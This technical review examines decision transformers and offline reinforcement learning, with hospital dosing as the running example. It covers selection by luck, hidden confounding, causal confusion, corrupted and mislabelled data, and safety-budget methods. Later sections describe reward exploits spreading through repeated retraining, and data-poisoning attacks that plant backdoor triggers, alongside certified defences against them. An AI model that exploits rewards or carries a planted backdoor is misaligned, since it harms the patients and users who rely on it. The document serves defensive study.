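The bound describes a selection of patients from the log. If good luck contributed to their outcomes, running the model on new patients does not reproduce those outcomes, because the user cannot give the new patients the same luck.

Suppose 20,000 logged patients received the same first dose. Half responded well, and ordinary care then brought all of them to the target return. The other half responded badly. Doctors gave ten of these patients a very large second dose, which brought five to the target and killed the other five. Nobody else died, and none of the remaining 9,990 reached the target.

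| | Patients | Reached target | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded well | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Responded badly, ordinary dose | 9,990 | 0 | 0 |
| Responded badly, very large dose | 10 | 5 | 5 |

An ideal return-conditioned model would have a death rate of 1 in 4 among new patients, a thousand times the logged rate of 5 in 20,000 (1 in 4,000). Half of new patients will respond badly, as in the log. Every logged patient who responded badly and still reached the target had received the very large dose, so the model gives that dose to all the new patients who respond badly, and half of them die. The bound seems to allow at most twice the logged death rate, because about half the logged episodes reached the target, and none of those successful episodes contains a death.

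For a single decision, the limit of 1/α would have held even if luck affected the outcome, because no action can become more than 1/α times as common. Here, a chance event came between two decisions. After a bad response, only 5 in 10,000 logged patients reached the target, so the relevant fraction for the second dose is 0.05% rather than 50%. A target that is easy to reach at the start of an episode can require extreme actions after bad luck, even though it never exceeds the highest return in the log.

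In a reply to Marks's essay, Tomek Korbak points out that a version of the method that gives higher rewards exponentially more weight has the optimism bias that Villaflor and colleagues described.

A program could also apply the selection separately at each step, but then the factors can multiply. Suppose staff raise a dose in 30% of hours, independently from hour to hour. They would raise it ten hours in a row about six times in a million. A program that picks from the top half of the staff's actions each hour can raise it up to twice as often, or in 60% of hours. Ten increases in a row would then happen about six times in a thousand, 1,024 times as often. Another reply to Marks makes the general point that actions can each look human but add up to a course of action that no human would follow.

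Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses this problem by applying the idea to whole policies and treating the unknown harm as a penalty missing from the reward. The theory covers environments with a finite number of states. An ordinary decision transformer does not carry out this calculation, so a user cannot assume that the theory's guarantee applies to it.

### Unfamiliar states and retraining

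Unfamiliar states are also a problem in the vase example. Someone replying to Marks pointed out that people who avoid vases leave no record of what to do right next to one. If the model gets too close by accident, its behaviour may become erratic, as with the driver who never recorded a recovery from the verge. Marks accepts this risk but notes that image and text generators usually produce normal-looking output even from gibberish, which suggests that a model in a strange situation would at least behave predictably and safely.

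Normal-looking output is not enough for medical decisions, because a dose that is normal for most patients may kill an unusual one, and staff are less likely to question it than an obviously wrong dose. The experiments with different target returns do not show how the models behave in unusual cases. Nguyen and colleagues, Tanaka and colleagues, and Yang and Zhang tested the response to requests but did not deliberately place their robots in unfamiliar states.

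An online decision transformer adds its own episodes to the log and keeps learning, which is how Marks hopes to exceed human performance. One critic in the replies argues that if it finds a way to exploit the reward by chance, that single example could change its behaviour at once, because the example is evidence that much higher rewards exist.

Marks replies that a decision transformer imitates past episodes with the requested reward and does not plan how to obtain that reward. If the program stores 10,000 episodes and conditions on the top 5%, it imitates 500 episodes, only one of which contains the exploit. The new policy should therefore use the exploit about once in 500 episodes, which would give people time to notice.

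This answer works for an ideal model conditioned on a percentile, but not for one conditioned on the highest reward in the log. The exploit is the only example with that reward, so the ideal model copies it every time. The critic's worry about generalisation also remains, because a real network may not match the frequencies in its data so exactly.

Even with ideal imitation, the delay may be short. Suppose the program replaces all 10,000 episodes in each round and the exploit always earns a top reward. The exploit's share of the model's behaviour can grow by a factor of 1/α, here 20, each round, from 0.2% after the first to 4% after the second, 80% after the third and 100% after the fourth. Marks suggests keeping half the training data human. The shares would then be 0.2%, 2%, 20% and 100%, so the exploit would spread more slowly in the middle rounds but still take over by the fourth.

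Marks also proposes that people give negative feedback when the unwanted behaviour first appears. That could work for an obvious exploit such as breaking a vase. It would be much less reliable for kidney damage that appears weeks after a dose, because reviewers would see only good blood pressure readings while the behaviour spread.

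## Which errors and biases does it take over from the log?

Staying close to the log protects people only if the log is sound. A decision transformer can reproduce faults in its data even when the user requests a sensible return and every state resembles those in the log.

### Causes that nobody recorded

Suppose a log covers 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones, but does not record how ill each patient was. The doctors could see the difference, and gave a high dose of a drug to 80 of the severely ill patients and 20 of the mildly ill ones.

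| | High dose: patients | High dose: deaths | No high dose: patients | No high dose: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The high dose lowers the death rate in both groups. But the patients who received it died more often overall, because most of them were severely ill. Severity is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome.

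A model conditioned on survival learns from the 149 survivors, of whom 67 received the high dose. It therefore gives the high dose to 45% of patients, although the doctors gave it to 50% and the best policy would give it to everyone. If the log recorded severity, the same method would give the high dose more often than the doctors did, to 83% of severe patients instead of 80% and to 21% of mild patients instead of 20%.

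Because the model chooses doses without knowing the severity, 26.6% of its patients would die, compared with 25.5% of the doctors' patients and 22.5% if everyone had the high dose. A value-based method would do worse on this log. Recorded survival is 67% with the high dose and 82% without it, so the method would never give the high dose, and 30% of its patients would die. Return conditioning changes the doctors' habits only slightly, which limits both the damage from misleading evidence and the benefit from sound evidence. A decision transformer that always takes its most probable action would also withhold the high dose from everyone, so it loses this protection.

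A larger log with the same percentages would lead to the same wrong answer. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that the recorded variables generally do not determine an action's causal effect without further assumptions or information. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) says that many offline methods do not account for this problem, and proposes estimating how much uncertainty hidden confounding adds and making the learner allow for it.

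Another approach uses proxies, which are recorded signals that correlate with the hidden factor. If that factor is the severity of an illness, a proxy could be a blood test whose results worsen as the illness does. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, considers doctors who choose doses based on patients' sensitivity to the drug, which the log omits. In its simulated tests, a policy corrected with proxies kept a high reward under strong confounding, while an uncorrected policy got worse.

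Without a good proxy, an analyst can assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors affected the choice of treatment and calculate the range of possible results. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) develops such a method, which can also search for improvements on an existing standard of care. In the example, severity changed the odds of a high dose by a factor of four in either direction. An analyst who allowed for that much hidden influence would conclude that between 42% and 79% of patients would survive if everyone had the high dose, and between 55% and 89% if nobody did. The true figures, 77.5% and 70%, lie within these ranges, but the ranges overlap so much that the analyst cannot tell from the log which policy is better.

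### The model's own actions as evidence

Hidden causes create a further problem once a sequence model starts to act, because the model treats its own past actions as evidence about the world. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion.

In their simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize, so every logged opening reveals a prize. A model trained on this log without the expert's knowledge picks each box half the time and predicts a prize with certainty after either choice, but it gets the frog half the time. Its prediction is unreliable because only the expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was.

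The same can happen on a hospital ward. In the dosing log, 80% of the patients who received a high dose were severely ill. If the model gives a new patient a high dose, that dose becomes part of the model's input history, and the model chooses the next treatment as if the patient had an 80% chance of being severely ill, when the true chance is still 50%.

Ortega and colleagues distinguish self-delusion, in which the model's own choices mislead it about the patient, from ordinary confounding, such as the doctors' choices distorting the drug's apparent effect in the dosing table. The target return can have an effect similar to self-delusion, because it also enters the model as if it were an observed fact. Of the 149 survivors in the log, 61% were mildly ill, so a request for survival makes the model act as if a new patient were probably mildly ill. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning*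 (2023) explains that, in general, conditioning on a common effect of two variables, here severity and dose, creates a misleading association between them.

The remedy is to treat the model's actions as interventions, which tell it nothing about their hidden causes. If θ is the hidden cause, a the action and o the result, the two ways of updating are

- ordinary conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
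- intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a.

Ortega and colleagues show the effect of this factor with a five-armed gambling machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the expert picks arm 3, the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, rise sixfold (0.6 / 0.1). If the pull pays nothing, those odds fall by a factor of three (0.75 / 0.25). A model that treats its own pick as an expert's therefore doubles the odds that arm 3 is best after pulling it and winning nothing.

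In one of three runs, such a model chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times and was not the best one. In another run, it settled on a different wrong arm. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it ended up choosing mainly the best arm in all three runs.

### Why a fixed log is not enough to cure it

A network can learn the correct updates if an expert who knows the hidden cause watches it act and says at each step what they would have done. Like DAgger, this method requires letting a half-trained model act. Ortega and colleagues described learning the same task from a fixed log alone as an open problem. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the log does not show what would have followed. An episode that does contain that action may come from a different kind of patient.

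*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) proves that demonstrations can be enough on their own if the hidden cause never changes during an episode, the expert keeps returning to the same states, and there are infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length. Hospital patients meet none of these conditions. However, Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to matter little when the observations reveal the hidden cause almost completely.

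Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar five-armed task for 2,000 steps. In some settings, the model that had learned only from the log picked an arm at random and repeated it to the end despite constant negative feedback, so it had a one-in-five chance of being right. With slightly more or less reliable feedback, or a slightly more or less reliable expert, the same method could match the expert instead. A hospital would find such an abrupt change hard to predict. A method that learned by interacting matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

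*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports the problem in a small transformer trained to open a padlock with 15 switches. The logged experts knew the whole code, but the model could not see five of the settings, which changed from game to game. The measured error in the model's predictions of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after further training on its own attempts, with failures labelled as failures. A larger model or more expert data would not have reduced this error. The further training hardly changed the model's success rate, which went from 16% to 17%.

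Douglas and colleagues also describe an error in which the model judges an action by how the players in the log followed it, even if the model itself would follow it better. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A first-round heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Players who choose at random therefore win a quarter of their games after a first diamond and half after a first heart. A model trained on their games and asked for a win starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although it would play the remaining rounds perfectly. Similarly, a drug that needs close monitoring looks bad in the log of a ward that seldom monitored it, even if the model would monitor it well.

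Retraining the model repeatedly on its own successes provably produces the best policy eventually. Štrupl and colleagues report negative results on repeated retraining, but their method also relabels failures at one goal as successes at another, so the two findings are compatible. However, retraining on the model's own successes requires live practice, as DAgger does.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

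Even when the log records everything the expert saw, the model may rely on the wrong part of it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light. On the road it brakes only when the light is already on, so it may not brake for a pedestrian.

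Past actions can mislead a model in the same way. If nurses leave an infusion rate unchanged in nine hours out of ten, a model that always repeats the last rate is correct 90% of the time, but all its errors occur in the hours when the patient needed a change.

De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A network given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but drove only about half as far and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. When De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the screen in Pong, prediction also improved and play got worse.

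Decision transformers read past states and actions, so they can have this fault. Chen and colleagues found that a longer history helped in most of their Atari games, so the harm is not inevitable. But behaviour cloning performed worse when Swamy and colleagues gave it the last five steps in two simulated robot tasks.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then search for the subset that causes the expert's actions. On two simple control tasks, the search took only tens of episodes, but each was a live trial. The alternative is to ask an expert about selected situations, but this did not work on the Atari games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) offers a remedy that uses only the log, but it addresses only the tendency to repeat the previous action. Swamy and colleagues prove that interaction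 is necessary to prevent the errors from accumulating, so they doubt that methods using only the log can have strong guarantees.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the problem as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. It finds that each known case has needed its own remedy or costly questioning of an expert, and that nobody has shown that a remedy for one case works for another. The cases include large robot models that largely ignore changes to their written instructions, perhaps because the camera images overwhelm the instructions. The decision transformers that gave little weight to the requested return have a similar fault.

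### Failures that are missing

Even a large log of competent work may contain only a few recoveries from danger. Suppose one patient in 1,000 collapses after a dose and staff save half of them. A log of 10,000 patients would then contain ten collapses and five rescues. If the staff followed the same protocol every time, the log has no examples of the alternatives, and requesting a higher return cannot supply them. Value-based methods lack these examples too, and a penalty on unfamiliar actions gives little guidance when every action is unfamiliar in that state.

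A log of experts' decisions can also make a dangerous action look safe. In the prize-or-frog game, the log contains no frogs because the expert never opened the wrong box. Similarly, a drug that experienced doctors give only to patients who can tolerate it will seem harmless for everyone, unless the log records how the doctors chose those patients.

Early mistakes are especially harmful for a model that has learned only from a log. Swamy and colleagues prove that an interactive learner can match the expert in the long run if the hidden cause becomes clear over time and mistakes are recoverable. They also show that in some problems, early mistakes by a model trained on a log reduce its performance for the rest of the episode. In their five-armed task, log-based learning worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, because the log then covered more of the situations that the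 model's own actions would lead to.

Researchers can deliberately disturb an expert to record how the expert recovers, as Wang and colleagues did in the driving game. De Haan and colleagues point out that researchers may be unable to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained model would reach. For data on a real patient's collapse, researchers usually have to choose between a simulator and whatever rare cases the hospital has.

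### Outcomes scored wrongly

Suppose a hospital measures survival to discharge and counts patients who leave for a hospice as survivors. Doctors often stop vasopressors before such a transfer. A model conditioned on survival will then stop these drugs more often, because those episodes count as successes in the log.

Random scoring errors do less harm than systematic ones, but even a few can matter if the user requests the highest return in the log. If a typing error gives ten patients in 10,000 a return of 40 instead of 4, an ideal model asked for 40 imitates the care those ten patients received. A range check would find these ten patients but not the hospice patients.

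Value-based methods can be insensitive to wrong rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that on many benchmark logs, offline methods learned safe and effective policies even when every reward was zero or had its sign reversed. Because these methods are pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, they favor policies that stay within the log in the long term. If nearly everything in the log is safe, staying there is safe too, so a lack of failures in the log can sometimes be an advantage.

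According to its formula, the ideal return-conditioned model responds differently to wrong rewards. If all rewards are zero, every episode has the same return and the model just clones the behaviour in the log. If the signs are reversed, asking for the highest return makes it imitate the worst episodes. A real network that largely ignores its target return would be less affected.

Developers sometimes learn the reward from people's judgements of which of two episodes is better. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the learned reward depended on the wrong features even after many comparisons. A sequence model trained on episodes scored with such a reward would inherit the error.

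### Damaged records

Records also contain plain errors, such as faulty sensor readings and mistyped doses. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how different methods cope by corrupting 30% of the data in nine logs, most of them cut to a tenth or a hundredth of their usual size. The logs came from simulated walking robots, a robot kitchen and a robot hand. The errors were random or chosen to do as much damage as possible. The table gives average scores, on a scale where an expert would score 100.

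| Corrupted data | Errors | Behaviour cloning | CQL | Robust implicit Q-learning | Decision transformer | Robust Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | random | 27.2 | 2.8 | 25.4 | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| | chosen | 31.2 | 2.1 | 32.0 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Actions | random | 26.6 | 4.7 | 28.0 | 38.5 | 56.3 |
| | chosen | 6.3 | 2.7 | 19.2 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
| Rewards | random | 38.9 | 3.8 | 34.7 | 50.9 | 63.5 |
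| | chosen | 38.9 | 4.3 | 39.2 | 54.7 | 61.5 |

The ordinary decision transformer did better on average than behaviour cloning and both value-based methods, one of them a version of implicit Q-learning designed for corrupted data. Small logs explain part of this advantage. CQL scored about zero on the robot hand whatever was corrupted, so the shortage of data probably mattered more there than the errors. On one running robot, however, CQL beat the decision transformer under all three kinds of random error.

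Corrupted actions did the most harm to the decision transformer, because actions are what it learns to predict. In *Learning from the Unseen*, Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026) note that many real logs contain only a noisy substitute for the true action, as when a chart shows the prescribed infusion rate but the pump delivered a different one. Their method uses the next state as evidence of the action actually taken. It estimates how well a policy would perform but does not train one.

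Xu and colleagues' Robust Decision Transformer adds three defences. It randomly removes parts of the embeddings during training so that the network does not depend too much on any one part. It also gives less weight to examples with a large prediction error δ, using the factor exp(−βδ²). With β = 1, an error of 3 reduces an example's weight to about 1/8,000 of normal. Finally, it replaces extreme outliers in the log with its own predictions.

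These defences treat surprising records as mistakes. In a hospital, a surprising dose may be a typing error or the correct response to a rare emergency. A program that deletes such records would remove some of the few recoveries in the log.

### Opponents who play better than before

A model trained on an accurate log can still choose badly if the logged opponents were weak. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two actions both sometimes earned 6 against an opponent who moved at random. Against the best opponent, the first action earns 0 and the second earns 1. A decision transformer conditioned on a return of 6 does not reliably choose the second. Conditioning on average returns, as ESPER does, favours the first action because its average against the random opponent was higher.

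Their method, ARDT, replaces each return label with an estimate of the worst case:

label = lowest, over the opponent's logged replies, of (reward + best label available afterwards).

The method calculates the new labels much as a value-based method would, but considers only actions that appear in the log. An ordinary decision transformer then learns from these labels.

Tang and colleagues tested the three methods on Connect Four, using a mixture of weak and strong play as training data. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

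| Opponent's share of optimal play | Decision transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

ARDT held up better as the opponent improved, but it lost every game against perfect play, even though it moved first and the first player can force a win on the standard board. Results were mixed on simulated robots that an adversary pushed around. ARDT had the best worst-case return on five of nine logs when each method used the target return that had worked best for it in testing. The comparison did not include a value-based method.

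The worst case covers only replies that some opponent in the log made, so it doesn't include new tactics an enemy might use. All the test environments were also deterministic once both sides had moved. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to games that include chance.

### Faults planted on purpose

An attacker may also alter the log before training. In a backdoor attack, the altered data produces a model that behaves normally until its input contains a particular signal, called a trigger. Ordinary tests will probably miss the fault because they do not contain the trigger. *BAFFLE* (2022) points out that anyone who can alter and publish a dataset could carry out this attack without access to the environment or the training process.

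No family of offline methods seems to be immune to data poisoning. *CS-GBA* (2026) altered only 5% of the data, half as much as the earlier attack, and its targets included a value-based method that penalises unfamiliar actions. Kalra et al. (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, show that behaviour cloning is also vulnerable, and *TrojanTO* (2025) studies backdoors in models that learn from whole trajectories.

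Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. *COPA* (2022) presents the first such guarantee for offline reinforcement learning in general, and cites a proof that offline learning is harder to protect than online learning in a simplified setting. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines two guarantees that hold as long as the attacker makes no more than a stated number of changes. The first sets a minimum for the policy's average return. The second ensures, with high probability, that the policy takes the same action in a given state as it would have without the attack.

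The second guarantee is more useful for a single dangerous decision, but it shows only that the attack did not change the action, which could have been wrong even without the attack.

One way to guarantee that a limited number of altered episodes cannot change a decision is to split the log into parts, train a separate policy on each and take a majority vote. If 40 of 50 policies vote to raise a dose and the other 10 vote to hold it, an attacker who alters 14 episodes can change at most 14 votes, so raising still wins by 26 to 24. However, each policy learns from only 2% of the log, which may contain no examples of a rare emergency.

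## Can it be made to keep within a safety limit?

A high return can hide harm that the reward does not measure, and good hours can offset bad ones in the total. Several groups have therefore recorded harm separately and given the decision transformer a limit on it.

### A budget for harm

The harm done at each step is its cost, c. The policy should then

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] while keeping E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ κ,

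where κ is the budget and E again averages over all the episodes the policy might produce. In the dosing record, the designer could charge a cost of 1 for every hour in which the infusion runs fast enough to endanger the patient's fingers. If that happened in hours 2 and 3, the costs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The cost-to-go, which is the sum of the costs from the present step to the end, is 2, 2, 1 and 0.

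Value-based methods usually handle the budget κ by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ during training when the estimated total cost is above κ and lowering it when the estimate is below. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out two weaknesses. The first is that the cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms, because a policy with a true cost of 12 and an estimated cost of 9 passes a budget of 10. Overestimating reward by the same amount for every policy does no harm, since the best policy still looks best. The second weakness is that a new budget requires new training.

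### The Constrained Decision Transformer

Their alternative, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), adds a cost-to-go token beside each return-to-go token. The dosing record becomes 2, 2, 54, start at low dose; 3, 2, 58, raise; 2, 1, 67, hold; 1, 0, 71, lower. The model still learns by predicting the logged actions.

To run the model, the user sets a target return and a cost budget. After each step, the program subtracts the reward from the target and the cost from the budget. For example, if the user sets a target of 2 and a budget of 1, and the first hour brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the remaining hours have a target of 1 and a budget of 0. The user can set a stricter or looser budget for the next patient without retraining the model.

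The published procedure does not stop the remaining budget from falling below zero. One more costly hour would reduce a budget of zero to −1. No logged episode has a negative cost-to-go, so the model would be extrapolating just after the patient had exceeded the limit.

CDT also outputs a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action, and an extra term in the loss keeps this distribution from becoming too narrow. On one simulated car task, the version that output single actions reached 17.5 times the safety limit, compared with 0.45 times for the full method.

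### When the return and the budget conflict

Suppose the best logged return is 1 among episodes with a cost of 0, 2 among those with a cost of 1, and 3 among those with a cost of 2. A user who requests a return of 3 at a cost of 1 is requesting a combination that no logged episode achieved. The network might earn the return of 3 by incurring a cost of 2, or it might keep to the cost of 1 and earn only 2, and ordinary training does not determine which.

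Liu, Guo and colleagues add artificial examples to the log to make the model favour safety over return. Their program draws impossible pairs of return and cost at random. For each pair, it takes the logged episodes whose cost is within the budget, copies the one with the highest return, and relabels the copy with the pair's return and cost. In the example, it copies the episode with a return of 2 and a cost of 1, and adds 1 to every return-to-go label. The model thus learns to imitate the best safe episode when a request is impossible. The conservative regularisation of Nguyen and colleagues has a similar effect when the requested return is too high.

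In tests on five tasks with simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots, CDT's average cost was within the budget on all five. Without the artificial examples, its average cost was 35% to 89% over budget on all five, and it kept rising as the target return rose. A plain decision transformer with a cost token also went over budget on all five.

The method assumes that a policy can reliably reproduce any episode in the log, but it can't when the outcome depended on luck. A patient who happened to tolerate an overdose has a high return and a low cost, so the program may use that treatment as the example to imitate for many impossible requests. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore remove rare outliers and choose among several episodes near the best one. This helps when such cases are isolated, but a log may contain many patients who survived a risky treatment by luck.

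Another of their experiments suggests that the data may matter as much as the method. When they removed high-return episodes that exceeded the safety limit from the training data, ordinary offline methods with no such limit became much safer.

### Matching a cost or staying below it

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace many of the remaining violations to the way CDT learns. Its training maximises the likelihood of the logged actions, so the model treats the cost-to-go as a description to match. The user means it as a ceiling. With unlimited data, the ideal model is

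π(a | s) = β(a | s) × P(R, C | s, a) / P(R, C | s),

where C is the requested cost and β is the behaviour policy.

Suppose a gentle dose and an aggressive dose both led to a return of 3, the gentle one at no cost and the aggressive one at a cost of 2. If the user requests a return of 3 with a budget of 2, the formula gives the gentle dose a probability of zero, because no patient who received it had a cost of exactly 2. A budget of 0 would solve the problem, but the user would have to know already that a return of 3 is possible at no cost.

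Requesting both a return and a cost also makes suitable examples scarcer. If one episode in ten has the requested return and one in ten of those has the requested cost, only one in a hundred has both. Bai and colleagues extend the theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues to such pairs and find the same dependence on coverage and near-determinism. As printed, however, their inequality for cost limits only how far the cost can fall below the request, while a safety guarantee would need to limit how far it can rise above the request.

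### Estimating the cost of each action

Their remedy, RCDT, trains one network to estimate future reward and another to estimate future cost. In outline, its loss is

weighted imitation error − η × Q(s, â) + λ × C(s, â),

where â is the model's action, Q and C are the two estimates, and η sets the influence of the reward estimate. The weights favour episodes with high returns and with costs below a reference level. The program raises λ when the estimated cost exceeds a reference budget and lowers it otherwise. The user can still change the budget at run time, but the method again depends on an estimate of cost. If that estimate is too low, the penalty relaxes when it should not.

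*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes QPT, a program that uses similar estimates during training and when the model acts. QPT gives the transformer several pairs of target return and budget, and gets a proposed action for each. It rejects actions whose estimated future cost exceeds the budget and carries out the remaining one with the highest estimated reward.

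In a test on a hopping robot with a speed limit, the plain model's cost was 1.49 times the budget. Adding CDT's artificial examples reduced this to 0.65, and the complete method reduced it to 0.45. Most of the reduction came from these relabelled examples. The value estimates contributed more to reward, which rose from 0.54 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is the best return recorded for the task.

### Choosing a return that the budget allows

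Two other methods address the conflict between return and budget by estimating which returns are achievable. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *GAS* that CDT cannot put safety first because it receives return and cost as inputs of equal priority. GAS trains one network to estimate the highest return the log supports from the current state within the remaining budget, and another to estimate the cost that goes with that return. The policy receives both estimates along with the user's request, and learns mainly from actions that did well within the budget.

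GAS also cuts episodes into shorter stretches, which restores some ability to stitch because a good hour in a bad episode can serve as an example. GAS uses no transformer, because Liu, Li and colleagues found that CDT did about as well on one task with a memory of one step as with ten. Like the elastic decision transformer, GAS may therefore choose a treatment without taking into account a patient's earlier bad reaction to a drug.

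*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) handles several budgets at once, such as separate limits on collisions, driving too fast and driving too slowly. For each limit, a small network predicts the return that the remaining budget allows, with a variance that expresses its uncertainty. The program combines the predictions into a single target return, giving more weight to the more certain ones. If the collision network predicts 60 with a variance of 25 and a speed network predicts 80 with a variance of 100, and their weights are otherwise equal, the combined prediction centres on 64. That is still above the 60 that the collision budget seems to allow.

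### Results on the common benchmarks

Most of these tests use DSRL, a public collection of logs for learning under safety limits. Its data comes from three simulators. In Safety Gymnasium, simple robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards, and walking robots must obey speed limits. In Bullet Safety Gym, balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots run or circle within boundaries. MetaDrive simulates road traffic.

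The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost exceeded the budget. The last column shows a very simple alternative, behaviour cloning on only the episodes that stayed within the budget.

| New method and test | Tasks | New method over budget | CDT over budget | Cloning of safe episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCDT, all three simulators | 34 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| QPT, all three simulators | 38 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
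| GAS, tight budgets, Safety Gymnasium and Bullet Safety Gym | 12 | 0 | 8 | not tested |
| CORMA, two or three budgets at once, same two simulators | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The newer methods clearly improve on CDT, but the zeros make them look more reliable than they are. Hu, Wang and colleagues used the evaluation results to choose which settings to report, taking the one with the highest reward among those that stayed within the budget. A hospital could not choose settings this way without trying them on patients. On three of the four tasks with buttons, QPT stayed within the budget but scored below zero, meaning its return was lower than the lowest recorded for the task. RCDT was not tested on the button tasks.

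Simply cloning the safe episodes exceeded the budget on only one of the 38 tasks in QPT's tests. QPT's main advantage over the clone is higher reward, especially in MetaDrive, where QPT averaged 0.71 and the clone 0.36. For a single budget, selecting safe data seems to provide much of the safety. However, the clone did badly in CORMA's test, where several limits applied at once.

The averages also hide variation. On one task, GAS had a mean cost of 0.99 times the budget with a standard deviation of 0.2, so some runs probably went over budget. Replacing CORMA's final network with a transformer put four of the ten tasks over budget.

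### A drone with an adjustable target return

*Decision Transformer-Based Drone Trajectory Planning with Dynamic Safety-Efficiency Trade-Offs* (Ji, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the target return itself, rather than a separate cost, to adjust how much risk a drone takes. The reward counts the occupied map cells near the drone, so a high return means flying close to obstacles, which is usually faster. A low target should therefore produce a wide, slow path. The log came from two existing planners and a more cautious one that Ji and colleagues designed, all of which steered around obstacles. This unusual reward makes sense only because of that, since in a log with crashes a high return could also mean that the drone was about to hit something.

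The model conditions only on the reward over the next two steps, because the return for the whole flight would depend on how cluttered the unknown terrain ahead was. When Ji and colleagues used the return for the whole flight, the drone hit obstacles. With windows of five or ten steps, its path eventually became unstable or unreasonable.

On simulated maps with randomly placed obstacles, a target of 10 gave an average flight time of 39.5 seconds and two obstacles within half a metre. A target of 0.5 gave 54.5 seconds and one such obstacle. The cautious planner designed for the log was safer still, with 0.5 obstacles, but took 73.6 seconds. A real drone also flew a slower and wider path at the low target.

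This is the clearest demonstration that a user can make a decision transformer more careful without retraining it. But the target return sets a preference rather than a limit, because no setting guarantees a minimum distance from obstacles. Each simulated result is an average of five experiments, which is too few to learn much about rare crashes.

### Certifying the data

None of the methods so far gives a guarantee that holds without strong assumptions about the environment. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) provides one, but for the training data, not the policy. The method relies on people to judge which of two short clips looks safer and whether a whole episode exceeded its budget, instead of requiring a cost for each step.

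The method first trains a network on the comparisons to score how safe each state is, then ranks the episodes by their average score. People then label 200 episodes, drawn at random from the log, as within or over budget. The method uses these labels to set a cutoff in the ranking and trains a behaviour clone on the episodes above it.

With α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the episodes are over budget. Suppose the program first considers the top 15% of episodes, and 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall among them. If a quarter of this selection were over budget, the chance of finding four or fewer such episodes among the 30 would be about 9.8%. This is below the 10% limit, so the program certifies the selection only if four or fewer of the 30 are over budget. It then tests larger selections in the same way and stops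 at the first one that fails.

The guarantee requires a random sample, correct labels, and a ranking and list of thresholds fixed before the sample is drawn. It holds however patients or robots behave, and even if the safety scores are poor. It applies to one run of the procedure on one log and does not cover future patients.

If the scores are poor, the method should not certify anything. It issued a certificate on 4 of 15 tasks and made a cautious selection without one on the other 11. The 10% limit applies to the chance that the method issues a certificate and the certificate is wrong, so certificates that are rarely issued can still be unreliable. On one walking robot, fewer than 1% of random samples led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong.

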